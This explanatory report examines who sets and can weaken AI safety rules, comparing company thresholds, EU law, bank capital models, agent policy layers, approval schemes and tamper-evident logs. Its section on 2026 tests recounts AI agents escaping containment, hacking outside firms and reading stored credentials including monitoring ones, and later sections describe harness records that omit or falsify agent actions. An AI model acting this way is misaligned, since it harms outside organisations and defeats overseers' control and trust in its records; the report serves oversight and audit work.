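Perplexity scores are hard to compare between models because developers cut text into fragments differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole document, with −Σ ln pᵢ = 2,000 for both. If one model's software cuts the document into 1,000 fragments, its perplexity is e², or about 7.4. If the other's cuts it into 1,250, its perplexity is e^1.6, or about 5.0. A threshold of 6 would catch only one of them, even though they predicted the document equally well. Developers could agree to score per character instead, but they would still have to agree on which text to score.

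According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The published scores also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold while better reasoning made its model much more dangerous. OpenAI's proposal to use other evaluations as well helps only if someone specifies which ones count.

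### Who declares a threshold crossed

Both companies make the decision themselves. Anthropic's research threshold is met "if we determine" that its conditions hold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the policy. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the oversight trust. The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being just as risky.

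At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the group's role more loosely than the framework does, saying that determinations "may be reviewed" with it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026 the company dissolved the preparedness team that owned the framework.

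Still, a company can declare a threshold crossed even when doing so hinders its own work. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had already acted on the possibility. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training, a large training run on hold, and extra monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing power it monitored.

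This is good evidence that self-written thresholds can bind. It can't show how often companies fail to declare a crossing, because outsiders rarely learn about borderline cases that a company decides not to declare. OpenAI also writes the condition for ending a halt, since Critical capability stops development only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's security controls for High capability are mostly principles, such as "least privilege", which make the actual security hard to evaluate. The wholesaler's equivalent would be a promise to resume payments once "appropriate checks" were in place.

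Anthropic itself argues that outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate.

### What a law adds to the list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice limits how far developers can set their own safety rules. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories with the most capable models to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't drop one because it doesn't fit the company's own criteria. However, each signatory decides the criteria for accepting a risk. It normally does this by defining tiers of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and it must justify its choices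 and allow a safety margin.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one signatory used this freedom. Published in May, it explains how the company's practices meet the Code and California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same thresholds as the California law. OpenAI's own separate framework sets far higher thresholds of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

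The lower figures may change less than they seem to. The upper two tiers for cyber and biological risks repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. A model that could help cause 60 deaths now falls within the definition of a serious risk, but the capabilities that move it up a tier are much the same as before. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing beforehand. The Code thus put manipulation back on the list that OpenAI had shortened in 2025, but has not yet led to a threshold for it.

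Article 5 of the AI Act takes both choices away from the company. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits eight practices, including social scoring, scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A developer can't remove this ban by revising its own framework.

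| | Company thresholds | EU Code of Practice | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the harms | Company | Code names four; company looks for others | Legislature |
| Who sets the level | Company | Company, with reasons | Legislature |
| Who first judges whether a case is over the line | Company | Company | Company |
| Who can overrule that judgement | Company's board | European Commission, when enforcing the Act | Authorities and courts |
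| Manipulation | OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 | On the list; OpenAI has no tiers yet | Prohibited if significant harm is likely |

The company still makes the first judgement under Article 5. It has to decide what "significant harm" means and turn the answer into policy, and an employer might describe an emotion-recognition tool as a safety device. But an authority or a court can later reject the company's interpretation.

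Legislators can also write narrow rules. The ban on real-time facial recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement and has several exceptions. Article 5 wouldn't stop the wholesaler from paying €14,000 to a stranger. A statute can't list the forbidden states of every payments system, though it can name a few practices that almost no deployer should engage in.

### What banks did with their own estimates

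Banking offers a rare chance to measure what happens when a company sets the numbers in its own rule. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. Under the older approach, regulators set the amount with a formula based on fixed categories of borrower. The international standards known as Basel II let banks apply to use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower will default. A lower estimate reduces the capital required, which saves the bank money. Supervisors had to approve the models, so this was only partly self-regulation.

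Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany, using records of individual loans. Banks moved their portfolios to the new approach one at a time, so for some years the same bank had loans under both the old and new approaches. The study compared loans whose estimates affected the capital requirement with loans at the same bank whose estimates did not. The 2016 working-paper version found that the estimates used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

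This difference is large relative to how rarely business loans default. If a bank reported a 1% probability of default and the true rate was 1.5% to 2%, borrowers would default 50% to 100% more often than reported. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than loans made under the older approach, yet had lower capital requirements.

The banks' underreporting looks much more like a response to incentives than a shared mistake. Surprise at the financial crisis can't easily explain the difference between the two sets of loans, because the same bank would have been surprised on both. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans with understated risks, which suggests that they knew more about the danger than they reported. In the published version, banks that had more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

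The study is a limited guide to AI because it covers one country and few AI rules turn a company's estimate directly into a sum of money. But declaring a threshold crossed can also be expensive, as the pauses and extra monitoring for Astra show. More importantly, AI risk estimates are harder to check. Researchers could catch the banks' error because they could see which of thousands of borrowers later defaulted. There is no such record for a threshold defined by thousands of deaths, so an AI company could understate a risk by a similar proportion for years without anyone being able to show it.

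### When the deployer should write the rule

Even so, there are strong reasons to let deployers write many rules. The wholesaler's staff know that one supplier always invoices in March and that another has just changed its name. A regulator would need a long time to learn this for one company, and couldn't do it for thousands. Deployers can also move quickly. The risk department can block a new kind of invoice fraud the day after it appears. OpenAI began introducing stricter isolation for its research systems within weeks of its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. By contrast, Article 5 of the AI Act began to apply nearly four years after the Commission proposed the Act.

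In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compared three ways to regulate firms. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, or a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. It can also require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer called this last approach management-based regulation and examined it in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A food producer, for example, identifies the points where contamination could enter its process and decides how to control each one. They argued that this approach works best when firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and when the regulator can't easily measure results.

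AI deployers fit both conditions, but so did the banks, whose borrowers differed widely and whose true risks supervisors could hardly observe in advance. Letting the firm write the rule makes sense when results are hard to measure, but that same difficulty makes a self-serving rule hard to detect. Coglianese and Lazer knew that firms' interests may diverge from the public's, and their approach doesn't let firms choose the goal, so a food producer decides where to put the thermometer but must still meet the legal requirement that the food be safe.

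The bank evidence therefore counts much more heavily against letting a deployer set the number that determines how much protection other people get than against letting it decide how to provide that protection. The wholesaler is well placed to maintain its supplier list, recognise suspicious invoices and decide which employee reviews a held payment. If it is too strict about these, it loses time and its own staff will complain. Setting the size of the limit, the meaning of "approved" and the period of the running total is different when customers bear part of the losses, because an error in the company's favour costs it little and may look like sensible business.

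One compromise is a minimum standard that the company can exceed but not weaken. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on such a minimum for banks that use their own models to calculate risk. Once fully in force, it prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement depends, from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. Banks can still use what they know about their borrowers, but they gain less from understating risk.

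The wholesaler's bank could similarly require a review whenever the total sent to a new account exceeds €10,000 in 30 days. The wholesaler could choose a lower limit or add its own rules, but it couldn't restart the count at midnight or treat a stranger as an approved supplier after a €50 payment. If the bank defined "new" by account number, the rule would also catch the €60,000 sent to the approved supplier's supposed new account. It wouldn't catch an agent that ordered €60,000 of unwanted stock from a genuine supplier whose account the bank already knew.

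## Who runs the layer and who can change its settings

Even if the wholesaler's bank wrote a perfect rule, the wholesaler's staff would still operate the layer that applies it. They could let €14,000 through without changing the €10,000 limit, because the layer's settings determine when it enforces the limit and on which agents.

### The administrator's powers

An administrator can edit the policy, grant an override, choose which agents the layer covers, or switch the layer to log-only mode, in which it records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Companies need all these powers. For example, a new rule may block valid invoices, so it makes sense to run the rule in log-only mode for a week before enforcing it.

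AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a governance layer in which a gateway intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and a policy engine checks them. In a sample policy from AWS, an agent called "refund-agent" may process a refund only if it is below $500. An administrator could raise that limit to $5,000 by editing one number in the policy.

Switching to log-only mode is just as easy. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes one setting that switches the whole engine between enforcing and logging. Each policy also has its own switch, which is easier to overlook. AWS says the engine allows a request only if an active policy permits it and none forbids it. Suppose the wholesaler has one policy that lets the agent pay invoices and another that forbids large payments to unapproved firms. If an administrator sets only the second to log-only, the agent can still pay the €14,000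 under the first, and the engine only logs that the second would have denied the payment.

Coverage depends on how the company connects its agents. In AWS's *PolicyEngine*, each gateway has one engine, which checks every tool call that passes through the gateway. If the wholesaler connects a new agent through a second gateway with laxer policies, those policies apply to the agent. An administrator can also attach a different engine to the existing gateway, a change that AWS classifies as requiring no interruption. Because nothing stops working when the rules change, the payments team has no reason to ask what happened.

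Tallam points out that policy engines of this kind, including those built on AWS's policy language Cedar, evaluate each request separately. To enforce a limit on the running total, another program must keep that total and supply it with each request. Anyone who can reset the total therefore has a less obvious power, because they can let the second €7,000 invoice through without changing the policy.

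An override can be much narrower than any of these changes. To pay the supplier who wants €40,000 by five o'clock, the finance director could authorise one payment of that amount to one account, with the permission expiring at five. Jing's single-use approvals already work this way. Switching the engine to log-only for ten minutes would also get the supplier paid, but it would let through every other request from every agent on the gateway. If the narrow override takes two days to obtain and the switch takes ten seconds, staff will probably use the switch.

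### The agent's own team, a security department or a vendor

The payments team knows the invoices and can correct a faulty rule within minutes. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a product that developers can run themselves by creating the engine, writing its policies and attaching it to the gateway. But the payments team also takes the angry calls from suppliers and can end them by loosening the rule.

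A different department can also run the same product. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that security, compliance and operations teams can set the rules without modifying the agent's code. The customer chooses the arrangement, so its bank can't tell from the purchase alone who holds the administrator rights.

Microsoft (2025) puts the company's IT department in charge more explicitly. Its Agent 365, a product for managing all of an organisation's agents, lets IT staff quarantine unapproved agents and limit who may create and manage agents. According to Microsoft, staff with the AI administrator role can publish, block, unblock and delete agents, give them new owners, and set rules that automatically flag agents without an owner or block risky ones.

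A security department has less to gain from paying a doubtful invoice, so it has less reason to loosen the rule. But it also knows less about suppliers, and it may leave a bad rule in place for weeks because the harm falls on someone else. One role can still hold a great deal of power, since the person who blocks an agent can also unblock it.

That role can gain rights without any decision by the customer. Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* announced wider rights for AI administrators over agents and their credentials. A customer who didn't want its administrators to have these rights had to remove them from the role. A product update could therefore have given wider rights to someone the wholesaler had appointed to a fairly modest job.

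Microsoft has also introduced an AI Reader role, whose holders can see how agents are configured but can't change anything. This would suit an internal auditor and fits NIST's advice to separate access control from audit. But nobody has the role until a Global Administrator or User Administrator assigns it, and those administrators also decide who becomes an AI administrator. To find out who can change the wholesaler's rule, an outsider would have to trace the appointments back to them, much as Saltzer and Schroeder did with O'Hara's file.

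With either company's product, the vendor supplies the software and the customer controls the policy. The table compares this arrangement with the two in which the wholesaler builds its own layer.

| Power | Payments team builds and runs the layer | Security department builds and runs the layer | Vendor supplies the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the policy | Payments team | Security department | Customer's administrators |
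| Grant an override | Payments team | Security department | Customer's administrators |
| Switch to log-only | Payments team | Security department | Customer's administrators |
| Choose which agents to cover | Payments team | Security department | Customer's administrators |
| Change the layer's code | Payments team | Security department | Vendor |

The vendor takes over only the last of these powers. A bank that trusts the vendor no longer has to worry that the wholesaler has tampered with the code. But the wholesaler's administrators, who may be the payments team itself, can still weaken the rule in every other way. The vendor is unlikely to object when a paying customer loosens a rule that protects someone else.

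### Two signatures

A common safeguard is to require two people to approve any change to the policy or the settings. If each approver wrongly accepts 5% of bad changes, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same bad change 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Adding the second approver would then reduce the number of bad changes accepted from 50 in 1,000 to two or three.

Approvers in the same company rarely make fully independent mistakes. Both may read the same misleading summary or want to go home at the same hour. Reliability engineers have a simple way to calculate the effect, the beta-factor model, which they developed for backup equipment such as two pumps that depend on one power supply. Let q be each approver's error rate and β the share of those errors that come from a cause affecting both of them. Then both approve a bad change with probability

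P = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term covers errors with a common cause, which affect both approvers at once. The second covers independent errors that happen to coincide. With q = 5% and β = 30%, the first term is 1.5% and the second is about 0.12%, so P is about 1.6%, nearly all of it from common causes. That is more than six times the 0.25% for fully independent approvers.

The obvious response is to add a third signature, but it does very little.

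| Approvers | Bad changes passed per 1,000, independent errors | Bad changes passed per 1,000, 30% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 50 |
| Two | 2.5 | 16.2 |
| Three | 0.1 | 15.0 |

The third approver can catch only the errors that the other two both made by coincidence, and there are few of those. Replacing the second approver with someone who thinks differently works much better. If that lowered β from 30% to 10%, two approvers would pass about seven bad changes in 1,000, fewer than half as many as the three like-minded approvers would.

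Nobody has measured β for people who approve agent policies, but some common causes are easy to identify. AWS lets staff write a policy in ordinary English, and software converts it into Cedar. If the conversion introduces a mistake and both approvers read only the English, both will miss it. One of them should read the Cedar version or, better, send a test payment through the layer. Pressure from a shared boss can also be a common cause. If the chief executive wants a change by five o'clock and both approvers work for her, β may be close to 100%, in which case the second signature adds almost nothing.

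Two-person approval also protects only the changes that require it. If the wholesaler requires two signatures to edit the policy but only one to switch the engine to log-only, the payments manager will use the switch. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, one person can tighten a rule, but loosening it takes more. The same approach would suit the switch well, with two people needed to turn enforcement off and one to turn it back on.

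### Who set up the tests that failed in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents were trying to solve hacking exercises and should have had no access to outside targets. The containment around these tests had the same purpose as a governance layer, although the tests were very different from tasks such as paying invoices. The companies have published unusually detailed accounts of who was responsible for the containment.

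The companies had a good reason to turn some protections off. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran its test without the filters that stop its public products from helping with dangerous cyber activity. This resembles a legitimate use of log-only mode, but it also meant that much more depended on the containment.

OpenAI configured and ran that containment itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026)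 reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI had an alarm that worked at least once and staff with the power to stop the test, but in June they did not use that power. Nobody outside the company knows how the on-call staff weighed the alert, and OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A separate department with the authority to halt tests might have stopped this one, if it had understood what was happening. The monitoring also had weaknesses, some of which outside reviewers later found in a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

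A company's list of people who can change the settings is incomplete if an agent can obtain their credentials. Axios reports that in the same episode, on 19 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the monitoring tool.

For Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, Irregular, an independent testing firm, provided the environment. Anthropic provided the model and told it that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither firm knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations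 that it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Both firms shared the error of assuming that the environment was closed, so the second firm added no protection against it. Reading a sample of the records probably wouldn't have helped. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking before the first run whether the machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

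Irregular's other customers had the same problem. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) quotes Meta's statement blaming a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular. People familiar with the case told Mann that the model had also changed the other company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google's model entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. OpenAI also reported an incident in an Irregular test, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

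| Case | Who configured the containment | Who ran it | Who noticed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face stopped the attack; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic | Irregular, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic | Irregular | Anthropic, in a review about three months after the earliest incidents |
| Meta | Irregular, according to Meta | Irregular | Irregular told the affected AI companies in late July |
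| Google | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular told the affected AI companies in late July |

The date in the last two rows comes from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, so its review may well have uncovered the fault for the other customers too, though the dates alone can't prove this.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. It presents this as reassuring, because one fault is easier to fix than several, and says it fixed the issue before the first disclosure. But this also means that one mistake defeated the containment for four of the largest AI companies. If each company had configured its own tests, they would still have made mistakes, as OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face suggests, but those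 mistakes might have been different and happened at different times.

Critics considered the mistake basic. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called Irregular's account "full of excuses" in The Record. Irregular replied, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, that real attackers use the internet, so a test without any access can underestimate what a model could do after release. That is a fair argument for deliberate, controlled access, but it doesn't excuse access that nobody knew about. According to Semafor's source, Irregular has since cut its tests off from the internet until it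 has a better process for containing models.

Hiring a contractor can still be sensible, because a specialist may know more about containment than the deployer's staff and has less interest in rushing a particular model to release. But the deployer must still check that the settings are what both parties believe they are. Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing process, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, and Anthropic is treating the fixes as though the responsibility were its alone. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that a customer also be able to learn, months later, which configuration its test used, who approved it and whether it turned out to be faulty.

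The wholesaler could apply the same lesson with little effort. If it hired a firm to configure its payments layer, one of its own employees could request a harmless transfer of €14,000 to an unapproved test account after every change of settings. Without this test, both firms might believe that the engine was enforcing the rule when it was only logging, even if they had a detailed contract.

### A pledge that its author withdrew

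A company that sets its own rules can also abandon them altogether, which is a more basic power than changing any of these settings. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a promise made in the first version, from 2023. The company had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Under version 3.0, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

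Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Alongside the change, the company promised regular risk reports and a public plan for its safety work.

The argument is a strong one, because a company that pauses alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage and may reduce the danger very little if three rivals carry on. But Anthropic faced competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is most useful to outsiders when keeping it would hurt the company. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told TIME magazine that the change was understandable but worried him. He argued that without a fixed point at which development stops, danger could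 build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic still halts some work voluntarily. In July it stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet. It deserves credit for that, but pausing some tests is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing the training of a new model, so the decision is weak evidence of whether the company would pause training.

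Anthropic amended its pledge more openly than an administrator who quietly switches to log-only. The company published the new text and its reasons, so anyone who had relied on the old promise could find out that it was gone. But they couldn't prevent the change, because Anthropic's board didn't need the consent of anyone the pledge was meant to protect. The wholesaler could give its bank a stronger position by putting the €10,000 rule into their contract, because it would then need the bank's agreement to change the rule.

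## What the layer's records can prove to an outsider

A contract gives the bank a say only over changes it hears about. If the payments manager suspends the €10,000 rule for ten minutes, the bank will learn of it only from records the wholesaler keeps. Several techniques make such records harder to falsify, though each still requires the bank to trust someone.

### A chain of three entries

Suppose the log for that afternoon has three entries:

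1. At 16:40 the agent asks to pay €14,000 to an unapproved firm, and the layer refuses.
2. At 16:52 the payments manager suspends the rule for ten minutes.
3. At 16:55 the agent asks again, and the layer allows the payment.

A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a text, like the digest that ties an approval to one exact payment. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, then

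h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

Suppose the three fingerprints, shortened here, are 7c1e, a94f and 03bd. The next day the manager rewrites the second entry to say that the finance director approved an exception. The rewritten entry's fingerprint is 5d20, which doesn't match the stored a94f. If she replaces a94f with 5d20, the third entry stops matching, because 03bd was computed from a94f. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses such a chain so that a check can report the first broken link.

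But the manager can recompute the third fingerprint too, and a computer could do the same for 50,000 later entries in seconds. If the wholesaler holds the only copy, the rebuilt chain will pass every check.

To prevent this, the wholesaler can send the latest fingerprint to an outside witness. If it sends 03bd to the bank at 17:00, the manager can still rebuild the chain the next day, but the new chain won't end in 03bd. The bank doesn't have to read or store the log. The fingerprint protects only the entries made before it, so if the wholesaler sends one each midnight, the manager has until midnight to rewrite the afternoon's entries.

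A dishonest wholesaler could also keep two logs and give the fingerprint of one to its bank and the fingerprint of the other to its insurer. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what agents do, calls this a split view and adopts a remedy from earlier research, in which several witnesses sign the same fingerprint before anyone accepts it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without any witness, the operator is still one of the parties an outsider has to trust.

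### Receipts and published policies

An auditor needs more than an intact log to check that the layer decided correctly. In AgentBound, the framework by Kaul and colleagues, every decision produces a receipt with the action, the versions of the rules that applied, a hash of the owner's rules, each authority's judgement and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt, and then the service that made the decision signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. An auditor who has the public keys and the old rules can check both signatures and rerun the decision. The auditor will notice if the receipt for the €14,000 payment lists version 3 of the policy and version 3 forbids the payment.

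But the wholesaler may control both signing keys, and could then sign a receipt for a decision the layer never made. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking AI services from outside, dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party suspected of cheating. That seems slightly too harsh, since a false receipt is still hard to disown once signed. If other evidence later contradicted the receipt, the bank could use it against the wholesaler.

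The wholesaler could also write a lenient "version 3" after the event. It can rule this out by publishing a fingerprint of the policy whenever the policy changes, because a different text wouldn't match the fingerprint published for that date. The fingerprint should also cover a secret random string, or a fraudster who knew the standard wording could try one limit after another until the fingerprint matched. An auditor would receive both the text and the string.

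A published fingerprint of a policy doesn't show that the layer loaded that policy. The fingerprint also has to cover the engine's settings, because switching the engine to log-only leaves the policy text unchanged. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) therefore wants the records of each run to identify the model, the tools and every control in force, so that an auditor can compare them with the documentation.

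### Hardware that certifies software

Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software the machine loaded. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software. When the outsider asks, the chip signs these fingerprints together with a fresh random number from the outsider, which prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. The outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.

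The IT firm noze describes two such designs in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In a scheme that Anthropic sketched with Pattern Labs in 2025, a server releases keys to a machine only if the machine's start-up measurements match the expected values. Google's Private AI Compute similarly gives a machine its credentials only after checking it against "internal reference values", so Google decides what counts as the right software.

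The wholesaler's bank could use the same idea but choose the reference values itself. It would examine one version of the layer and accept payment requests only from a machine that attests to running that version. The older payment tool that bypasses the layer would then no longer work at that bank. The measurement would have to include the policy and the log-only switch, and the bank would have to approve every update, which could become tedious.

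Attestation requires trust in the chip maker's keys and firmware, as Song notes. It also requires trust in whoever has access to the machine, who may be the wholesaler itself. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection on its H100 chip. The protection adds less overhead than cryptographic proofs. Song cites measurements in which it reduced a language model's throughput on an H100 by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

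| Technique | What it proves | Who can check | Whom they must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with a lodged fingerprint | Nobody has changed the entries since the lodging | Anyone with the log and the lodged fingerprint | The witness, and the deployer for what it logged |
| Signed receipt | The recorded decision follows from the named policy | Anyone with the receipt, the public keys and the old policy | Whoever runs the service and holds its keys |
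| Published policy fingerprint | The deployer had committed to this text by that date | Anyone who receives the text | The deployer, to have loaded it |
| Remote attestation | The machine started the expected software | Anyone who knows the expected fingerprints | The chip maker, and whoever can reach the machine |

### Actions that never reach the log

All four techniques can work perfectly even when the log is missing entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident agent logs, states that completeness is not one of its goals. It protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that every event arrives.

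Log entries can disappear even when everyone acts in good faith. When Jing ran the test cases one after another, the full layer logged every step. But when two processes wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of the entries vanished without an error message. The loss was 21.93% with four processes and 31.32% with eight. If the wholesaler ran eight payment agents with the same fault, about 313 of every 1,000 entries could be missing, and a hash chain computed over the other 687 would still verify. Jing fixed the fault by making the processes take turns, which reduced the loss to zero in every test but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Numbering each action before logging it would reveal such gaps, but not actions that bypassed the layer.

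Widely used agent software has similar gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness, the program that calls tools for an agent and usually writes the record of the run. When a model's reply contains several tool calls, SWE-agent, a popular harness, rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of SWE-agent's records lacked calls the model had made, and nothing in the records revealed this.

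Dai and colleagues then made another harness falsify its record as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, because it protects whatever the harness writes, whether or not it is true. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

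Zhao gives a short proof that no better seal can solve this. The proof compares two versions of last March. In the first, the wholesaler's agent made two payments, both with approval. In the second, it also made a third without approval, and the wholesaler left that payment out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "The rule held" would be wrong in the second case and "the rule was broken" would be wrong in the first, so the auditor can soundly conclude only that the log can't settle the question.

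The remedy is a second record that the audited party doesn't write. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of the traffic between harness and model and checked it and the harness's record against each other. On one set of runs, they found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In another set, a language model given only the harness's record detected about half the alterations. But the researchers ran the ledger themselves. If a deployer ran both the harness and the ledger, a bank would again have to rely on one party's account. Zhao's worked example has the same problem, because the second and third records come from other departments of the same firm.

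For payments, the bank's own list of transfers already provides a good second record. A transfer without a log entry suggests that somebody bypassed the log or deleted entries from it. An entry for a payment that the bank never made suggests that the payment failed or the entry was invented. The bank would need to give the agent separate credentials to distinguish its transfers from a clerk's. The bank's list also wouldn't include payments from the wholesaler's account at another bank.

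The comparison can reveal a breach more easily than it can confirm that none occurred. Zhao shows that one unapproved transfer refutes the wholesaler's claim if the list of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim requires a record that would have shown any violation, wherever it happened.

Emails and file changes have no equivalent of a bank statement. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt and publish it, encrypted, to a log that several witnesses countersign. The agent's operator then can't suppress the record, but only the agent's owner can decrypt the receipts. If the owner is also the deployer, a customer would still have to ask the deployer to decrypt them.

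Even complete, matching records can describe a bad payment. The log and the bank's list would agree about the €60,000 sent to the approved supplier's false account, because the account details were false before they reached the layer. The records also don't show whether the policy was adequate. If the running total restarts at midnight, the daily payments of €9,900 would all be recorded as within the rule.

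### Proof of which model replied

A log may show that the wholesaler called a model but not which model responded. This matters if the wholesaler promised its bank to use a particular tested model, because the model supplier could quietly substitute a cheaper one.

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with that fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the proof can then check, without seeing the weights, that the model produced the reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (fragments of text) was about 19 megabytes and took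 about 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

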